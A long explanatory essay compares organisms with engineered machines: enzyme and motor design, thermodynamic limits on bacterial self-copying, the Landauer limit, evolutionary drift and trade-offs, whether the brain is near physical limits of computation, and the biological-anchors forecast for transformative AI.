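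Demand is not always enough. Many kidney patients need something better than dialysis, and it still cannot replace all of a kidney's functions.

The effects of supply chains and customer demand are hard to separate, because a good supply chain reduces the demand for self-sufficient machines. A factory that can buy cheap motors has no reason to make its own. Ellery is trying to 3D-print electric motors from materials available on the Moon, where shipping is expensive enough to justify making them locally. If self-copying machines developed faster there than on Earth, that would suggest that low demand had held them back on Earth.

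### What automated design has changed

AI protein design is close to a natural experiment on the search explanation, because the software changed much more than the manufacturing did. Bacteria could already make proteins from a designer's DNA sequence. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, became accurate enough for wide use around 2020, and programs that generate new proteins soon followed. If search was the main obstacle, progress should have sped up shortly afterward.

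Automated search has closed the gap between designed and natural enzymes for some easy reactions and is narrowing it for harder ones. By 2025, the best designs straight from a computer were about as efficient as typical natural enzymes. Some of this progress came from better physical calculations, also a form of automated search, which produced the fast enzyme for the Kemp elimination.

Motors have improved less. In 2022 David Baker's group designed protein axles that fit inside protein rings, but the axles turn at random and use no fuel. Most design programs optimize for one stable shape, but a motor has to move through several shapes in sequence and link those changes to a fuel's reaction.

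Silk is a more doubtful case. Nuber and Stein (2025), in *Biological Engineering*, report that AI methods can design proteins more mechanically robust than spider silk. But engineers still have to spin those proteins into long threads, and a better sequence solves only part of that problem. Nuber and Stein list the cost and difficulty of manufacturing complex structures among the main limits on copying biology.

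Automated design has helped with both self-assembly and self-copying but has closed neither gap. In 2024 Baker's group reported protein cages with up to 960 subunits, nearly 100 nanometres across, but the cages are built from a few kinds of repeated part and do not grow or repair themselves. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used an AI model to write genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of about 300 worked. The resulting viruses still depend on their host's ribosomes, so they come no closer than SpudCell to making all their own parts.

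Automated search has also made running and flying robots much more agile, because programs that learn in simulation try far more movements than an engineer could. The same methods have done little to improve the batteries that limit insect-sized robots. Automated design has not brought comparable gains in self-repair or in gathering carbon and nitrogen.

These results make search a strong explanation for the gap in enzymes and a partial one for the gap in agility. They are weaker evidence against it elsewhere, because the tools are only a few years old and mostly design single proteins or movements. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, argues that a much more capable designer could find machines that evolution cannot reach, because evolution works through small changes that mostly have to be useful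 one at a time. That may be true, but a designer who found a better molecular factory would still need a way to build the first one.

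## Does a lasting gap show that biology is near a physical limit?

A lasting gap does not show that organisms have nearly reached a physical limit, meaning a bound that the laws of physics set under stated conditions. ATP synthase works close to such a limit, but a typical enzyme is at least a thousand times less efficient than physics allows, and engineers have struggled for decades to match either.

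### From a gap to a limit

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers have tried hard to match an organism at some task.
2. They are still behind.
3. If much better performance were possible, they would have come closer to it by now.
4. So the organism must already be near the best that physics allows.

Inferring a physical limit from a lasting gap assumes that engineers have tried hard to match the organism and that their machines are still behind. The first assumption is often false, because few customers want what the organism does and few people have worked on the problem. The second depends on the measure, since a machine can produce more power than the organism but have less endurance.

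The third premise fails even when the first two hold. The organism shows that its level of performance is possible. A limit just above that level would explain why nobody has surpassed the organism, but not why engineers haven't matched it. Something else must be keeping engineers below that level, and it could do so whether the limit was near or far.

The gap at a given task is the organism's performance divided by the best machine's. The room above biology is the performance physics allows divided by the organism's. The size of one doesn't determine the size of the other. By 2025, for example, computer-designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination had caught up with a typical natural enzyme, but natural enzymes were no closer to the diffusion limit.

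A lasting gap is some evidence that designs better than biology's are hard to find, because if they were common, engineers who tried many different materials and methods should sometimes have found one. But it doesn't show that such designs are impossible, since engineers have explored only a small part of what could be built.

The table makes both comparisons for five tasks.

| Task and measure | Organism compared with the limit | Engineers compared with the organism |
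|---|---|---|
| Making ATP, share of energy captured | Near (75–96%) | Far behind |
| Catching scarce nutrients in water, initial rate | Near (half the maximum, with about 800 transporters) | Level, until the binding sites fill up |
| Speeding up reactions, efficiency of a typical enzyme | Far (1,000 to 10,000 times below) | Behind on most reactions |
| Insect flight, share of fuel energy that becomes muscle work | Far (about a tenth) | Far behind in flight time |
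| Fixing nitrogen, energy used | Some way off (3.7 times the minimum) | Ahead (1.4 times the minimum) |

Insect flight is the clearest case of organisms outperforming engineered technology while far from a physical limit. Insects waste most of their fuel, but sugar holds far more energy per gram than a battery.

### The heat of copying a bacterium

Self-copying is one of the widest gaps, so it is a good case for testing how close biology is to a physical limit. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) derived a lower bound on the heat that a self-copying system must release.

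The second law of thermodynamics requires total entropy, a measure of disorder, to rise or stay the same. England used a stricter version, in which a process that is harder to reverse has to produce more entropy:

heat released / kT + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(forward probability / reverse probability)

The internal entropy here includes that of the bacterium, its food and the gases around it. For a simple replicator that copies itself at a rate g and turns back into its ingredients at a rate δ, the right-hand side becomes ln(g/δ). The minimum therefore rises with faster growth, which increases g, and with greater durability, which reduces δ.

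For *E. coli*, the reverse process would start with two cells and end with one, the other having turned back into food. Nobody can measure the probability of that. England replaced it with an event that should be more likely, in which every peptide bond in a cell happens to break. The estimate has four steps:

1. A peptide bond lasts about 600 years in water, and a cell has about 1.6 billion of them.
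2. A growing cell keeps adding bonds, so the likeliest way for it to disintegrate is quickly, within about a minute. The chance that a given bond breaks in one minute is about 1 in 300 million, and the natural logarithm of that is about −20.
3. The other cell cannot simply pause. It would almost certainly divide, so one of its daughters would have to disintegrate too, which doubles the figure to about 40 per bond.
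4. England's own arithmetic gives 42, so the cell must release at least about 42 kT of heat per peptide bond.

England estimates that putting the new cell's molecules in order adds at most another 10 kT per bond. So most of the energy is needed to make something durable quickly, and much less is needed to arrange its parts.

An *E. coli* cell growing at full speed releases about 220 kT per peptide bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule in all. That is 5.2 times the minimum, which England rounds to "less than six times." The 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, put the minimum at about 75 kT per bond and concluded that the bacterium was within a factor of three. Its formula included the number of bonds inside the logarithm, which made disintegration look much less likely than it would be if each bond broke independently. The published version removed that term, so its factor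 of six should be used instead of the preprint's factor of three.

Growth rate has little effect on the minimum heat because it enters England's formula through a logarithm. A bacterium that divided twice as fast would have to release only about 1.4 kT more per bond, which would raise the minimum by about 3%. England points out that *E. coli* might therefore grow much faster without releasing more heat, if heat were the only constraint. The ribosome's speed is a far tighter constraint, limiting doubling to about once every four minutes. So *E. coli* may be within a factor of six of its minimum heat but far below the growth rate that the same bound would permit.

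Durability can make a larger difference. England considered a laboratory RNA molecule that doubles every hour by joining two pieces with a bond that lasts about four years. The natural logarithm of four years over one hour is about 10, so each copy must release at least 10 kT, and the reaction releases about 17 kT. The same bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 26 kT. That is more than the reaction releases, so by this reasoning DNA could not copy itself at that speed with that reaction. Cells copy DNA much faster, but they use an enzyme that clamps onto the strand, and England notes that this enzyme would also speed up the reverse reaction.

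### Kolchinsky's objection

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no universal relation of this kind exists. In England's derivation, δ is the rate at which a replicator turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from, but Kolchinsky shows that a self-copying system can't do this at a fixed rate per copy.

Suppose a molecule X copies itself by converting an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X. In the reverse reaction, two copies of X meet and one turns the other back into A. Doubling the population therefore makes the reverse reaction four times as frequent, so the rate per copy doubles instead of staying fixed.

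A lone X might instead fall apart into A, but then a lone A must sometimes turn into X without help. Copying and spontaneous formation both convert A into X, so thermodynamics fixes the same ratio of forward to backward reactions for each. If X falls apart alone more often than by the reverse of copying, it must also form alone more often than by copying, so it hardly counts as a self-copying molecule.

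The contradiction does not arise for real replicators, because they decay into something other than the materials they used to copy themselves. A dead bacterium, for example, does not turn back into sugar and oxygen. So copying and dying are separate processes, and the energy that one uses puts no general limit on the rate of the other.

Kolchinsky illustrates this with the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Using that rate for δ gives a minimum of 7.6 kT for the whole cell, less than the energy from a single ATP. The actual figure is about 3.3 × 10^11 kT, more than 40 billion times as much, so the bound is correct but too low to be useful.

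The RNA example has a different problem, because England used the rate at which water breaks the bond and assumed that the true reverse reaction was slower. That reaction uses pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, and can remove a nucleotide in about a minute when pyrophosphate is plentiful. A minimum calculated from the four-year figure is therefore not guaranteed to hold.

The general inequality still holds, because it compares a process with its exact reverse and does not depend on anything about replicators. The measured heat of 220 kT per bond is also unaffected. England's minimum of 42 kT holds if the exact reversal of cell division is less likely than the breaking of every peptide bond. England thinks it is much less likely, because carbon dioxide would also have to turn back into oxygen. In that case, a proper calculation might put *E. coli* even closer to its limit. The probability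 England assigns to the bonds breaking has about 29 billion zeros after the decimal point. Kolchinsky agrees that reversal is absurdly improbable too, but doubts that intuition can tell which of two such events is less likely.

The factor of six is therefore a plausible estimate for one bacterium under one set of conditions, and it doesn't establish a general limit on how efficiently anything can copy itself.

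### The Landauer limit and protein synthesis

Another way to look for a limit is to count the information a cell handles. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released when one bit is erased, kT times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Erasing a bit reduces its two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses, and they do so by absorbing heat.

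*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) applied a general form of the Landauer limit to protein synthesis. For each position in a protein, the ribosome must select one of 20 kinds of amino acid. Reducing 20 equally likely possibilities to one takes at least kT ln 20, or about 3 kT. The cell uses the equivalent of four ATP, or about 77 kT, which is 26 times the minimum. The best supercomputers of the time used nearly 200 million times the Landauer limit per bit operation.

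The ribosome's advantage is real, but the two machines do different jobs. A ribosome adds about 20 amino acids per second, while a computer chip runs billions of cycles. The ribosome also uses part of its energy to form chemical bonds, and the 3 kT minimum does not include that energy.

The factor of 26 also depends on what counts as the computation and on the starting mixture. Two of the four ATP are used to prepare the amino acid before it reaches the ribosome, and leaving them out halves the factor to 13. Including the energy needed to copy the gene into RNA roughly doubles the factor. If the ribosome drew from a pool with only two kinds of amino acid, one of them present as a single molecule, the minimum energy would fall by about two orders of magnitude.

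England's minimum for the same peptide bond is 42 kT, about 14 times as high as the minimum from Kempes and colleagues. The two are compatible because they apply to different tasks. The minimum from Kempes and colleagues is for getting the sequence right, with no time limit, while England's is for producing a durable cell within 20 minutes. A claim that biology is near the physical limit is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the speed and any other conditions held fixed.

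A low factor also does not show that evolution pushed the ribosome toward its limit. Kempes and colleagues acknowledge that most chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient.

### Why evolution stops short

Natural selection favours an improvement only if it makes enough difference to reproduction. Chance also affects which individuals leave descendants. This effect, called genetic drift, is stronger in small populations. The biologist Michael Lynch argues that it creates a drift barrier. As a trait improves, each further gain usually adds less to reproductive success, until the gains are too small for selection to outweigh drift.

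Lynch (2012) places the barrier where the advantage falls to about 1/(2Ne). Ne is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute genes to the next generation. It ranges from about 10,000 to a billion across species (Lynch and Menor, 2025, *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*). Selection has little effect on advantages below 1 in 20,000 when Ne is 10,000, or below 1 in 200 million when Ne is 100 million. An enzyme that improved reproduction by one part in a million could therefore spread reliably in the larger population, but in the smaller one its spread would depend almost entirely on chance.

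Mutation rates provide the best evidence. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour accurate copying of DNA. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that mutation rates are roughly inversely proportional to effective population size, over a thousandfold range. If a physical limit on accuracy set the rate, species with small populations should copy their DNA about as accurately as those with large ones. Most species must therefore be well short of any such limit, though the most accurate could still be near it.

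Evidence for other traits is thinner. The same paper notes that bacterial enzymes are slightly better than those of more complex cells, which tend to have smaller populations. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* reports that ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, can grow nearly ten times as fast as organisms of the same size in several other groups. Ciliates' effective populations also seem to be about ten times as large, but estimates exist for only a few species.

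Lynch and Menor simulated populations evolving toward an ideal value of a trait. When mutations were equally likely to raise or lower the trait and the ideal lay in the middle of the possible range, the typical distance from the ideal shrank with the square root of population size, so a population 100 times as large was a tenth as far away. Population size could have a particularly strong effect when the ideal lay at the edge of what mutations could produce. A trait at a physical limit is in that position, because nearly every mutation makes it worse.

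Trade-offs can also keep an organism from performing any one task as well as possible. *ParTIpy* gives the example of a finch's beak, which cannot be ideal for both cracking seeds and picking out insects. Biologists describe such cases with the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot get better at one task without getting worse at another.

If each task has a single best body form, and performance falls with distance from that form, then the front for two tasks is the straight line between the two best forms on a graph of body measurements. For any form off the line, some form on it is closer to both best forms, so selection should move the species onto the line. With three tasks, the front is a triangle.

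Darwin's ground finches fit this pattern. When the birds are plotted by five measurements of their beaks and bodies, the points lie close to a plane and form a triangle. The species near its corners specialize in probing for insects and nectar, crushing large hard seeds, or crushing small soft ones. *E. coli* has a similar trade-off between making ribosomes for growth and making proteins that protect it from stress. As its food runs out, its gene activity shifts along a nearly straight line from growth to protection. Triangles and lines can have other causes, but these match what the organisms are known to do.

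A species on the front may look wasteful to an engineer who measures only one task. England makes the same point about *E. coli*, which has to survive in many environments, so we shouldn't expect it to be perfectly suited to a warm flask of broth. An engineer who needs only one task can give up the others, and may then beat the organism at that task without better technology.

Evolution also has to modify inherited designs rather than rebuild an organism from scratch, and every intermediate form has to survive. The nerve fibres in a human eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells. The better arrangement is physically possible, but vertebrates would have to evolve through many intermediate forms with worse eyes to reach it.

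The genetic code is even harder to change. Nearly all organisms use the same 20 amino acids. Changing what a single three-letter DNA sequence codes for would alter thousands of proteins at once, which would almost always be fatal, even if the new code were better in the long run.

### Limits of physics and limits of materials

*Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* (Noosphere89, 2022) started an online debate about how good evolution's designs are. One participant argued that cells already copy themselves using close to the minimum energy, so tiny robots could not do it with much less. Another pointed out that no animal runs on nuclear fusion. Fusing hydrogen releases tens of millions of times as much energy per gram as burning sugar, so animals are very inefficient by that standard.

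The Landauer limit and the diffusion limit hold for any machine under their stated conditions, whatever it is made of. Other limits apply only to things made of biological materials. For example, the ceiling on how much sunlight a plant can store assumes a plant's pigments and chemistry, so a crop could be close to that ceiling while physics still allowed much more, as solar panels show.

The inequality behind England's bound is a law of physics, but the figure of 42 kT comes from the lifetime of a peptide bond. In MIT News, England says the minimum depends on "what the bacterium is made of" and how fast it grows. A replicator with less durable parts could have a lower minimum.

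This distinction affects what an engineer should try. If an organism is near the limit for proteins, a better protein will bring little improvement, but a different material might bring a lot. One fibre made with carbon nanotubes, for example, was much tougher than spider silk. If the limit comes from physics, changing the material won't help, but changing the task might. ATP synthase leaves little room for improvement in making ATP from a flow of protons, but an engineer who only needs to turn a wheel can use an electric motor.

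## Is the brain near the physical limits of computation?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and estimates of how close that is to the physical minimum differ by a factor of tens of millions. The brain uses far more energy than thermodynamics requires. But it may be fairly close to the best efficiency a conventional computer could achieve, depending on how much computation a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, performs each time it passes on a signal.

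### Yudkowsky and Cannell

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, compared the brain with ATP synthase. He argued that ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient because it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it. Brains are much newer, and to send a signal they let thousands of ions flow across each stretch of nerve fiber and then pump them back. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows at its temperature.

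The brain's age and importance are by themselves weak evidence that it is near the physical limits of computation. Rubisco is also ancient and vital, yet it is slow and prone to reacting with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. There has also been selection pressure to save energy in the brain, which makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network*.

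The engineer Jacob Cannell reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), estimating that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a computer of any size. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the Landauer limit and ignored the energy needed for analog computing and wiring.

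### What does one synaptic event compute?

At body temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith used this number as a ceiling on the computing needed to match the brain. If each basic arithmetic operation requires at least one erasure, the brain cannot be doing the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith thought the real requirement was probably much lower, and that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough.

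The brain's synapses transmit roughly 10^14 to 10^15 signals per second. Dividing the brain's power use by this rate gives each signal enough energy to erase between 7 million and 70 million bits at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If each signal did no more than erase one bit, the brain would be using that many times the minimum.

But a synapse also has an adjustable strength, or weight, that changes the effect of an incoming signal, so neuroscientists often model a synaptic event as a multiplication. The table shows how close the brain is to the physical limits under different assumptions about how much computation each event performs.

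| Assumed work per synaptic event | Minimum power for the whole brain | A 20-watt brain's excess |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.3–3 microwatts | 7–70 million times |
| An 8-bit multiplication that erases only its two inputs | 5–50 microwatts | 400,000–4 million times |
| An 8-bit analog multiplication using 100,000 noisy charge carriers | 0.16–1.6 watts | 12–125 times |
| Multiplying, storing and updating the weight in a conventional digital circuit | 1.6–16 watts | 1–12 times |

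Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the second row. Cannell bases his estimate on the last two rows, which use figures from *Brain Efficiency* and from a later debate about it. The two sides disagree about whether physics requires the much larger amounts of energy in those rows, and Cannell gives three reasons to think that a practical computer needs that much.

### Reliable bits

Cannell's first reason is that erasing a reliable bit takes more energy than the Landauer limit. A computer can store a bit as a particle in one of two energy wells with a barrier between them. The chance that random motion carries the particle over the barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If the barrier is 40 times the thermal energy, or about one electronvolt, the chance is around 4 in a billion billion per attempt. Cannell argues that erasing such a bit releases all of this energy,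 which is nearly 60 times the Landauer limit.

The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil (2023) replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a bit needs a high barrier, but that erasing the bit need not waste the barrier's energy. DaemonicSigil later simulated a machine that recovers most of that energy. It lowers the barrier between two wells, raises the unwanted well slowly enough for the particle to drift into the other, and then restores the barrier. The particle has usually left before much energy goes into lifting it.

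Cannell objected that moving the barrier must use energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves in the same way every time, so it creates no new information to erase. Mike Frank, a computer engineer whose work both sides had cited, joined the discussion under *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. He explained that the 40 kT figure applies to conventional machines, which throw away the energy in their signals. A more complicated procedure can get closer to the Landauer limit, but it generally takes longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to operate the controls.

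Experiments support the idea that computation requires more energy when it is done faster. Physicists have erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead, and the average heat released approached the Landauer limit as they slowed the process down. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (Dago and Bellon, 2021) attributes the extra energy needed for fast erasure mostly to friction when the memory has heavy friction, and to the memory heating up when it has little.

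The energy needed to erase a bit also depends on the procedure. In *Refining Landauer's Stack*, Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield (2020) found that when the controls follow the same sequence forward and backward in time, this energy grows without limit as the chance of error approaches zero. They recommend controls that lack this symmetry. DaemonicSigil's procedure lacks it because the barrier falls before the well rises.

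Cannell's figure of 40 kT describes conventional machines well, but it is not a law of physics. Speed is also a weaker explanation for energy use above the physical minimum in a brain than in a chip, because neurons operate about a million times more slowly than transistors.

### Analog multiplication

The second reason concerns the precision of analog devices, which represent a number by the size of a current. A current consists of separate charge carriers, and if 100,000 cross on average, the count varies randomly by about the square root of that, or roughly 300. The device can therefore distinguish only about 300 levels, slightly more than the 256 levels of an 8-bit number. Each additional bit of precision takes four times as many carriers.

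Cannell assumes that each carrier needs at least 0.1 electronvolts, about 4 kT, which gives the third row of the table. As support, Cannell notes that roughly 100,000 ions cross the receiving cell's membrane in a typical synaptic event.

DaemonicSigil answers that nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. A digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers and erase only the 16 bits of input, using less than a ten-thousandth of Cannell's energy. This is thermodynamically correct, but it assumes that the device can avoid erasing its intermediate results, which an ordinary digital multiplier erases at every step. Cannell estimates that a conventional circuit that did everything a synapse does would need the equivalent of at least 100,000 one-electronvolt operations (the last row of the table).

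The minimum energy also depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell assumes 8 bits but cites measurements that put the average synapse at about 5. An analog device needs only about 1,000 carriers for 5 bits, which would lower the minimum a hundredfold. Cannell defends the higher figure on the grounds that synapses vary and the most precise ones account for most of the energy, and partly because artificial neural networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight while they learn.

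Some critics doubted that a synapse does as much useful computation as a multiplication. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), one commenter pointed out that a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal and then has to collect them. The commenter found it implausible that such a process could be close to any limit. Another compared the brain to a box of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10^15 operations per second, but nobody would say the gas performs them.

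Cannell replied that engineers rate a computer chip by the operations it can perform, even if a badly written program wastes most of them. That is a reasonable way to rate hardware, but a chip's multiplier can multiply any two numbers, whereas a synapse performs one noisy function that resembles multiplication over a limited range. A device that uses less energy might be just as useful to the brain, and nobody knows how much less it could use.

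### Wiring

Cannell's third reason is that most of a brain, like most of a chip, is wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometer long, each of which uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to copy a bit to the next. Moving one bit one millimeter therefore takes 10 to 100 femtojoules. At 10 bits per second, the brain's roughly one million kilometers of fibers would use 0.1 to 1 watt.

DaemonicSigil points out that the thermodynamic minimum energy for moving a bit is zero. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss, although Cannell considers both impractical for the short connections inside a chip.

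Ordinary wires are a more direct counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces a commenter's calculation for 100 meters of commercial coaxial cable. With a 1-watt input signal, the cable could carry 160 billion bits per second and would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. Cannell responded that "fundamental" was a poor choice of word, and that a thick cable saves energy by taking up much more space.

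The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains why real chips nevertheless come close to Cannell's number. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips send signals at that voltage, though a wire could carry a signal at 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose several hundred thousand times more energy than necessary. Tiny voltage converters or more sensitive switches could remove most of this loss. Byrnes thinks some of these devices are physically possible but does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

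Nerve fibers fit Cannell's picture better than metal wires do. A signal in a nerve fiber would quickly fade, so ion channels along the way have to regenerate it. Long-distance signaling therefore takes a lot of energy in a brain, but that is because nerve fibers are made of salty water and membranes instead of metal.

### Where the brain's energy goes

In 2021 the neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses only about 0.1 watts for computing and 3.5 watts for communication, or 35 times as much. This supports Cannell's emphasis on wiring. But they also found that a neuron uses about 10^8 times the lowest possible energy for its computing, which is even further from the limit than Yudkowsky claimed.

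The factor of 10^8 depends on counting only the information in a neuron's output. Levy and Calvert calculated that a neuron receives at least 2,000 synaptic signals for each one it sends. Counting a multiplication for every incoming signal would make the factor much smaller.

The division between computing and communicating is also uncertain. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites research that finds the most energy is used in the receiving cell, which has to pump out the ions that each signal lets in. Levy and Calvert count much of that work as computing, but their estimate of the energy it uses is far lower.

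There is better evidence that evolution has made synapses energy-efficient. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger electrical currents there would carry more information, but currents of the natural size carry the most information per unit of energy, so selection has apparently favored efficiency at that synapse. The experiments do not show whether a device that did not rely on ions could do the same job with much less energy.

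### Conventional and reversible computers

In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell said that the claimed limit applied only to conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed to be more careful about saying so. These computers erase intermediate results and discard the energy in their signals. Brains and all commercial chips work this way.

A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backward. It can avoid most erasures, so the Landauer limit does not set a minimum energy for each operation. Reversible computers are still experimental, and Cannell expects them to be large, slow and sensitive to noise. Errors would build up in them, and correcting those errors requires erasing information.

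Cannell thinks Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too, because the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant to a reversible computer. But Yudkowsky wrote about the thermodynamic limit, which applies to any machine, and the brain is nowhere near that limit. The narrower claim that the brain is within one or two orders of magnitude of what a conventional computer could achieve is plausible, but it rests on estimates of synaptic precision and on present engineering, so a better switch could overturn it.

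Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organized the prize for checking Cannell's work, began as a supporter but became much more skeptical. He judged the tile model of wires probably invalid but found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in computer design sensible. One of those trade-offs is between speed and energy. Cannell calculates that a brain-like computer using 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second would need about 10 megawatts at a billion cycles per second.

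### Brains and the chips of 2026

Chips have recently caught up with the brain on one measure, the energy used per basic operation. Cannell estimated that in 2021 a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, used about 30 times as much energy as a brain for a similar amount of arithmetic. The table updates the comparison using Nvidia's ratings for its chips. The figure for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 design, assumes that the chip draws about 2 kilowatts, as press reports suggest. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, and a multiply-add is the chip's nearest equivalent to a synaptic event.

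| Hardware | Precision | Energy per multiply-add or synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16 bits | 4.8 picojoules |
| A100 (2020) | 8 bits | 1.3 picojoules |
| B200 (2024) | 8 bits | 0.4 picojoules |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 bits | About 0.1 picojoules |
| Human brain | About 5 bits | 0.02–0.2 picojoules |

In Christiano's survey, the V100 chip is one to two orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain. Rubin is about level with the brain, though part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers. Rubin and the brain both use tens of millions of times the Landauer limit in energy for each operation.

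This comparison favors the chip. The brain's 20 watts cover everything the brain does, while the chip's rating assumes that every multiplier is always busy and that the numbers it needs are already nearby. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, a ratio of roughly 64,000.

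A brain avoids most of the energy use of fetching weights from memory because each synapse stores its own weight. Cannell estimates that a GPU needs at least 10 picojoules to fetch one 8-bit weight from a separate memory chip. A GPU that processes many users' requests together can use the weight for a thousand multiplications before replacing it, so the fetch adds only 0.01 picojoules to each. If it uses the weight only once, the fetch alone takes 50 to 500 times as much energy as a synaptic event.

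## Does machine cognition lag biology in the way these other technologies do?

Machine cognition started far behind the brain, but it has gained on biology much faster than self-copying machines or insect-sized robots have. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. But AI still needs far more data than a person to learn, and it does worse than skilled people at much professional work and at handling ordinary objects.

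### Forecasting AI from brains and evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, drew partly on how engineered technology has compared with the products of evolution to try to estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI). Epoch AI, a research group, explains that Cotra used the term for a single trained model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

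Nobody knew how much computing a transformative model would take, so Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount was enough. The brain probably performs the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and Cotra guessed that the model would need ten times as many. Training time was harder to estimate and depended on the horizon, which is roughly how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. The horizon is about a second for guessing the next word and may be years for running a company. Cotra's assumptions implied that training with 2020 methods would take about 10^30 operations for each second of horizon.

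Cotra considered three ranges of horizon and three other estimates, and gave each of these six biological anchors a weight.

| Anchor | What training would require | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^27–10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Long tasks, but only as many adjustable numbers in the model as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
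| Medium horizon | Tasks lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Tasks lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computing of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were too low. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took only about 10^23 operations. Cotra projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and estimated a 50% chance that a developer could afford a transformative model by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

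Christiano's survey of machines and organisms helped Cotra judge how far engineers' first versions would fall short of the brain. Christiano initially estimated that the brain was 300 times as energy-efficient as the V100 chip, based on 1,000 trillion operations per second on 20 watts for the brain and 50 trillion on 300 watts for the chip. He then reduced the gap to about 30 times, because the chip's operations were more precise than the brain seems to need and the chip moved more data for each one.

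The survey had more influence on the lifetime anchor. Cotra likened a brain's operations per second to the energy an organ uses, and its operations over a lifetime to the energy needed to build the organ. Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^24 lifetime operations by about 1,000, partly because Christiano had found that machines did worst on manufacturing.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, the blogger Scott Alexander passed on commenter David Schneider-Joseph's objection that dialysis machines and solar panels had little to do with the state of learning algorithms in 2020, and that comparisons with them would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This seems right. Even the V100 comparison measures energy, whereas Cotra needed to know how much skill an algorithm gets out of each operation. Chips have since roughly caught up with the brain in energy per operation, but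 that doesn't make the algorithms running on them better learners.

### Why 2050 now looks too late

Most forecasts of human-level AI now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He traces most of the error in Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast to one number, her estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

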